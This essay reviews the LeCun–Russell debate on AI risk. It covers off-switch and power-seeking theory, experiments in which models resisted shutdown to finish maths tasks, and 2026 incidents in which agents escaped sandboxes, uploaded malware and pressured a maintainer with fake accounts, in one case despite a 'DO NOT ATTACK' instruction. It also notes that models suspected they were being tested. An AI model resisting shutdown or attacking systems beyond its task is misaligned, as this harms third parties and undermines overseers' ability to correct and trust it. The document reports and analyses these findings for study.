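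Russell answered with climate change, which many people regard as an existential threat or close to one, and which nobody designed. Society created corporations to maximise profit. He wrote that fossil-fuel companies had begun planning for global warming five decades earlier, and had then outwitted the rest of humanity in a campaign to go on burning carbon. LeCun did not reply to the example, which is a good one against his claim about explicit design, even for a reader who doubts that warming could cause human extinction. LeCun had also weakened that claim himself earlier in the thread, when he wrote that failures to control corporations and governments were a more immediate existential threat than AI. Still, a corporation consists of people who can quit, leak or change their minds, so it is only a rough model of a machine with a fixed objective.

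LeCun also thought the discussion premature. Until somebody had at least the beginning of a design for an intelligent autonomous machine, he wrote, they were arguing about "the sex of angels". Russell called this a very weak argument, because his objection applied to any system that optimises a fixed, known objective, whatever its design. LeCun replied that essentially no AI system of 2019 was autonomous. He said engineers trained a system in advance to optimise an objective, and it then carried out its task without reference to that objective. Machines that found new strategies for themselves, he said, existed only in games and simple simulations, because they learned far too slowly for the real world.

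That was a fair description of the AI products of 2019, and it explains why Russell had to rely on toy models and corporations, but it does not show that people could wait. *Human Compatible* compares the problem to an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because the right time to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the danger arrives.

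### Bengio's summary and LeCun's list

Bengio tried to sum up the dispute midway through the thread. He thought it was about whether people could handle misaligned values, which they probably could, in his view, though he was not certain. He suggested that perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% probability of success and Russell was not. The figure was only Bengio's illustration, but people who nearly agree about the odds can still disagree about policy, because even a 0.1% chance of killing all 7.7 billion people then alive amounts to 7.7 million expected deaths.

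He was also afraid that one careless or greedy person might release a dangerous AI even if everyone else knew how to build safe ones. LeCun proposed using equally powerful AI systems to set the objectives of other AI systems. He compared them to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces fake examples and the other learns to spot them. Bengio answered that such judges tend to be biased, and that a generator trained against a fixed one fails by repeating the same kind of output. He concluded that learning a moral objective would take much more research, though he shared LeCun's dislike of Terminator stories in the media.

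Near the end, LeCun listed points he thought both sides might accept. Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so people must be able to update objectives and must do so whenever bad effects appear. There should also be an easy way to train the finer points of an objective through interaction, much as adults educate children. He thought the two sides disagreed about the risk of accidentally producing a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, with a bad objective that people somehow could not modify.

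This is a more generous and more exact account of the dispute than anything in the *Scientific American* article. Bengio's last comment addressed the remaining disagreement. He wrote that weak agents with misaligned values had done limited, local damage, but that more powerful agents find it easier to exploit gaps in the rules and do more harm when they succeed, which leaves less time to react.

### A machine unsure of its objective

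Russell wrote in the thread that there was "no hope" of working out the right values in advance and then putting them into a machine, so he did not want designers to write a longer list of penalties. *Human Compatible* proposes instead that the machine should aim to satisfy human preferences while being uncertain about what they are. It would learn about them from what people do and leave alone the parts of the world whose value was unclear to it.

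Such a machine can have a reason to keep its off switch working. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has an 80% chance of being worth 1 to its owner and a 20% chance of being worth −2. If it disables the switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If it leaves the switch alone and the owner stops the plan only if it is bad, the expected value is 0.8, because the owner's decision uses information the robot lacks.

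This advantage depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.8 − 1.2*e*, which falls below 0.4 when *e* is more than one third. The robot would then do better, by its own estimate, to ignore the owner. The advantage also disappears if the robot is certain of what people want, whether or not it is correct. Russell's proposal is attractive because it addresses the machine's reason to resist correction, which LeCun's list leaves out. However, it makes safety depend on how well the machine models human beings.

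Russell says little about LeCun himself in the book. He quotes LeCun's early statement about self-preservation and jealousy, and replies that the machine will acquire such aims anyway, as sub-goals. He does not credit LeCun with the argument about safeguard terms, although the airport example in effect answers it. Russell also went back to the *Popular Science* article that had set Gates against "genuine A.I. researchers", and pointed out that all four researchers it relied on had said the long-term safety of AI was important.

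### What Turner's theorems added

While the thread was running, Alexander Turner, a doctoral student at Oregon State University, was trying to formalize instrumental convergence mathematically. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) cited LeCun and Zador's article among works suggesting that fears of power-seeking come from treating machines like people. They proved that in many Markov decision processes, the tendency of optimal policies to seek power comes from the structure of the environment.

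Suppose an agent must end up permanently in one of three states, room A, room B or "off", which carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. "Off" has the highest reward in only two of the six possible orders, so the best plan avoids shutdown in the other four. With 99 rooms, the best plan avoids shutdown in 99% of the orders. Turner and colleagues mean roughly this by "most reward functions". They take any reward function, shuffle which states get which rewards, and count the results.

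They define the power of a state *s* as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* at the start, γ is the factor by which each step of delay reduces a reward, and E is the average over possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2, because the agent must take whatever reward is there. A state that lets the agent choose between two places and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. The theorems also cover a version of Pac-Man without its usual scoring. For most ways of assigning rewards to its states, the best long-run policy avoids immediate death, since a living player can reach many more states.

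Turner and colleagues stated that their results apply only to optimal policies in MDPs with finitely many states, and they only conjectured that such agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. The results also do not refute LeCun's main argument, because designers do not choose reward functions at random.

Turner reviewed the Facebook debate about a year later and thought it badly confused. He rejected the article's inference from evolution, but he thought LeCun and Zador were right to ask why the objective must reward seeking power, since people choose it. In his view, the participants should have discussed how likely power-seeking is to be optimal, given a particular environment and people's beliefs about the agent's objective. This would have improved the debate, since Russell and Zador spent much of the thread arguing about different environments.

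In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad challenges the use of reward-function counts to predict behaviour. He imagines replacing the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either designers have an easy fix, or the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do. He also notes that there are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but this does not make a decent person likely to harm her. These are strong objections to treating "most reward functions" as a forecast. They do not apply to the coffee robot, because Russell's argument begins with one particular objective.

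Turner later developed doubts of his own. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward in training shapes an agent's habits of thought, as a chisel shapes wood, and that the agent will not necessarily come to want reward. A footnote in a later version of the 2019 paper warns that the paper assumes reward functions describe a trained agent's goals, which is roughly true in some cases, such as chess with a reward only for winning, and false in others. Turner eventually agreed with a critic that optimal policies had been the wrong thing to study. Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) dropped the assumption of optimality and showed that similar tendencies arise in many kinds of decision-maker whose goals a designer can redirect by changing a setting. Even so, *The Veto Variable* (2026), which reviews both sets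 of theorems, calls it an open empirical question whether today's most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable at all.

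## LeCun's arguments since 2022 and the evidence on them

In 2019 LeCun could say that nobody had even the beginning of a design for an autonomous machine. Within a few years, companies had turned large language models (LLMs), which learn to predict text, into chatbots and then into agents that can work at a computer for hours without help. LeCun's arguments changed much less than the technology did, but researchers could now test some of those arguments on working systems.

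### Drives and the off switch

In 2023 LeCun told the BBC that the fear of an AI takeover was "a projection of human nature on machines". The remark condenses the 2019 argument about natural selection, and Russell's coffee robot example is still the main objection to it.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested how AI models respond to being switched off. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) treats their study as the most comprehensive of its kind. The researchers gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems, and each model had to request the next problem after finishing one. Partway through, a notice told the model that its next request would trigger a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

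They then simply told the models to allow the shutdown, which cut resistance to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time when told that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task. Its rate fell to 2% only when it was told that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Thorstad finds the high rates unsurprising, since the models had been told to finish a task and had no reason to think the shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He points out that nothing harmful was at stake, that this was one study of one task, and that most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. He also cites a follow-up by two DeepMind researchers, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda. When they told three leading models exactly how to comply, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained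 that the models were being shut down to be wiped and replaced by a more capable system.

That last result is good evidence for LeCun, because an animal that feared death would presumably fight harder on hearing such news. The original result is harder for him to explain, because nobody had given these models an instinct for self-preservation and three of them kept themselves running anyway. They may have been protecting the task, as Russell's coffee robot does, or they may have been unsure which of two conflicting instructions mattered more. It is hard to tell which from the experiment. In either case, a clear sentence usually solved the problem, and it would not have done so with a machine that had concluded it must never let people stop it.

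Thorstad also sees a gap in the theory. Staying switched on may help an agent with one of its goals without necessarily serving all its goals taken together, because the agent may also care about what people want. A catastrophe would also badly set back many goals. So anyone who predicts that an agent will resist shutdown while causing a catastrophe has to say what else the agent values and how much. LeCun has always planned to set those values in the agent's design.

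### Guardrails inside the objective

In 2019 LeCun proposed adding safeguard terms to a robot's objective. In a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, he described a whole machine built around such terms, a design he later called objective-driven AI. It chooses what to do in five steps:

1. A perception module estimates the present state of the world.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
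3. A world model predicts the states that those actions would bring about.
4. A cost module scores the predicted states. In the objective-driven version, the total is the cost of failing at the task plus the cost of breaking each guardrail.
5. The actor changes the sequence until the total is as low as it can get. The machine then carries out the first action, looks again and repeats the process.

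Suppose a robot has to carry boiling water across a kitchen where a toddler is playing. The short route has a task cost of 1, but the world model predicts a likely collision, which adds a guardrail cost of 10. The long route has a task cost of 3 and no guardrail cost. The robot takes the long route because its total cost is 3 rather than 11. Engineers hardwire the basic costs so that the robot cannot change them through learning.

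LeCun thinks an LLM cannot offer this kind of protection, which is why he has called LLMs unsafe by nature. In *Learning Abstractions*, a conversation published in *Daedalus* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he said that a pure LLM produces its answer piece by piece and does not search among possible outcomes for the best one. Companies improve its behaviour by training it further on examples of good answers. But there are infinitely many possible questions, so the training will always miss some, and on those a system that seemed brilliant may suddenly look stupid. A guardrail in LeCun's design would apply to every plan the machine considers, including plans for situations it had never encountered.

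LeCun was still arguing for objective-driven AI in an exchange with Bengio in February 2026. But in Seoul that October, he reassured reporters that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers, according to a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. The two positions are consistent only if he means that fine-tuning makes today's chatbots safe enough to use but would not be enough to make much more powerful machines safe.

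The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes replied to the position paper in 2023, arguing that it leaves the central problem unsolved because nobody knows how to write the right objective. In the kitchen example, the guardrail works only if the world model predicts where the toddler will go and the engineers have defined "collision with a person" so that toddlers count. If either fails, the short route scores 1 and the robot takes it. Collisions are also among the easier harms to define. A guardrail against deceiving people, or against gaining too much influence over them, would have to identify those things among concepts the machine had learned for itself.

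Hardwiring makes a mistake of this kind more serious. The machine cannot alter hardwired cost functions through learning, but people must still be able to correct them, as LeCun accepted in 2019. The machine may have the reason Bostrom described for resisting correction.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem, which Thorstad discusses, about an agent that can press its own off button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. Under six assumptions, the agent will reliably prevent the pressing whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the results, not about whether it has interfered with the button. A guardrail against interfering would break that assumption, so the theorem does not show that LeCun's machine must resist shutdown. LeCun therefore has a coherent answer to Russell. But he has not worked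 out the guardrail, and he says the machine itself still needs conceptual breakthroughs, so nobody can yet test whether the design is safe.

### Leaky sandboxes

LeCun used to say that only very careless engineers could produce a machine that ran out of control. In 2026 several AI systems attacked real computers during tests, and he blamed the engineers. In a *Fortune* interview published on 1 October, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he called the incidents "totally preventable". "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He said they should have been in sandboxes, which are sealed environments for testing software, but "the sandboxes were leaky and horribly designed". He added that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity.

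The interview named one incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. "Leaky" is a fair word for what OpenAI disclosed that month. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) noted that OpenAI's models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had by then found similar incidents of its own, and it gave a fuller account in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

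Much in that account supports LeCun. Anthropic described four incidents, all in exercises built by the same outside partner, in which a model had to retrieve hidden data from a practice network. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. The instructions did not say which systems were out of bounds. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task, and it believes that none of this would have happened in a properly isolated environment. In July it had gone further and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models.

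In September Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation, which had relied on the models' written reasoning that the internet around them was simulated. It now concluded that this reasoning was biased. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. Researchers reran the model from points midway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its actions unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs one at a time, without the task, were much more likely to recognise that the outputs came from a real system.

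The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often in reruns with hints that nobody had authorised the attack. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised where it was, though it carried on in most reruns. Anthropic described the common faults as biased reasoning and recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm to finish a task.

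The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a separate incident in July. The institute had deliberately given its agents internet access, so this was not a sandbox leak. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of the ten involved Mythos 5, which had 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison took much the same view as LeCun. He found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given that the institute had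 allowed internet access and turned off the filters that block hacking.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the institute then tested whether the model had simply been mistaken about its target. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), they rebuilt the situation as a simulation with no internet connection. A model on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary, and they edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Even after 16 edits, it attacked in every run. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

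Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 8% or fewer. Two of the six, including Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, never did. These results suggest that developers can fix the problem, as LeCun would expect. However, Anthropic's newer models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, which may explain why they behaved better. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it wrote that the outputs it was seeing were fabricated.

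LeCun is right that better isolation would have prevented the damage and that the agents were not rebelling. Järviniemi and colleagues think the bias in Mythos 5's reasoning probably came from a drive to complete its task. But nobody had asked it to attack strangers, and it did so under a heading telling it not to, so it was not really doing "exactly" what people asked. Even if that description were accurate, it would support Russell's argument at least as much as LeCun's, since it also fits the coffee robot.

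The incidents also weaken the case for LeCun's 2016 confidence in the people who would build such machines. He now says that laboratories building some of the world's most capable systems do not understand cybersecurity. Järviniemi and colleagues mention similar incidents with models from Meta and Google, so the problem was not limited to one company. In LeCun's favour, the mistakes were recoverable. The institute contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, and none of the agents tried to stop people from intervening.

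Mythos 5's training seems to have taught it to answer a question about harm correctly, but not to act on that answer in the middle of a long, difficult task. This gap supports another of LeCun's claims, since he expects this kind of failure from fine-tuning.

### World models and the time that is left

In 2014 LeCun said dangerous machines were "very, very far" in the future. He now argues mainly about how to reach human-level AI. He told Manyika he has no doubt that machines will one day match humans in every domain, but said this needs "a few conceptual breakthroughs" and will not come from making LLMs bigger.

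LeCun thinks LLMs lack a world model like the one in his own design. Predicting the next word is manageable because the number of words is finite. But nobody can list all the possible next frames of a video, and most of the detail in them is unpredictable. His alternative, JEPA, learns a simplified description of a scene, leaving out the unpredictable detail, and makes its predictions about that description. He said astronomers did something similar when they placed the Sun at the centre, which made the strange backward movements of the planets easy to predict.

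LeCun has a commercial interest in this argument. After leaving Meta (formerly Facebook), he founded AMI Labs, which is building world models for industry (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). But he held the view before he founded the company, having worked on predicting video for at least ten years before LLMs succeeded with text.

In lectures since 2023, LeCun has added a mathematical argument against LLMs. If each word has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the system never recovers, an answer of *n* words stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is 0.1%, that probability is 37% for 1,000 words and less than 0.01% for 10,000. By this reasoning, LLMs should fail at long answers of any kind.

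METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, tracks the length of the tasks that models complete half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. That length was about one hour in March 2025. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was up to 27 hours for public models and doubling about every 3.6 months. A task that long takes many steps, so agents that complete it must either make errors extremely rarely or notice and repair them, and LeCun's formula for accumulating errors does not account for repair.

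METR's tasks are largely software tasks whose answers a computer can check. The models did much worse on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit LeCun's view that LLMs do best where somebody can train them on the right answers, and METR's figures do not contradict his claim that they understand the physical world poorly.

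LeCun acknowledged this progress when he spoke in Seoul. According to 박's report, he said that today's AI merely reproduces knowledge that humans have accumulated, "except for mathematics and software development". That is a large exception, because the incidents of 2026 took place entirely in software, where an agent can do damage without understanding how physical objects behave. AI companies also use mathematics and software to build their models. Newsroom America mentions another METR study, which suggested that AI might already be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. LeCun's 2014 argument against runaway improvement relied on friction, but the two fields that matter most for improving AI have less friction than he expected.

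He also told the Seoul audience that AI advances gradually in many fields, so no superhuman machine could suddenly appear and rule humanity. With proper safety standards, he said, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft. METR's curve is gradual in that it has no sudden jump, but doubling every 3.6 months means growing tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two. If that rate continued and a safety standard took two years to agree, agents would by then be handling tasks a hundred times as long as when work on the standard began.

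LeCun expects people to stay in charge even of machines that are better at research than they are. "We will still be their boss," he told Manyika, comparing the relationship to a professor's with a PhD student, except that the student is supposed to become independent eventually. His reason was that people use these tools to help themselves. That explains why people will want to stay in charge, but their ability to do so depends on the guardrails.

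### From films to effective altruists

LeCun's tone has become more dismissive. In 2014 he called the danger a distant problem, but one "we have to take very seriously". Ten years later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked him whether AI would soon threaten humanity, he called the idea "complete B.S." In October 2026 he told Forlini that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity.

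His targets have changed too. In 2019 he and Zador argued against the scenario in *The Terminator*, and LeCun's disagreement with Russell was mostly about objectives and safeguards. In the *Fortune* interview he called effective altruism, a philosophical movement whose members have long worried about AI, "super toxic", and said that its followers in AI laboratories suffered from "paranoia". He called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "deluded" and "crazy". Amodei denies being an effective altruist. LeCun also said that when Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman warn that AI could kill everyone, they frighten the public and give the industry "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Some other sceptics, by contrast, think the warnings are a form of advertising.

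In 2015 the press counted Bengio on LeCun's side. The two shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton, and Forlini observes that LeCun is now the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned about the risks of AI.
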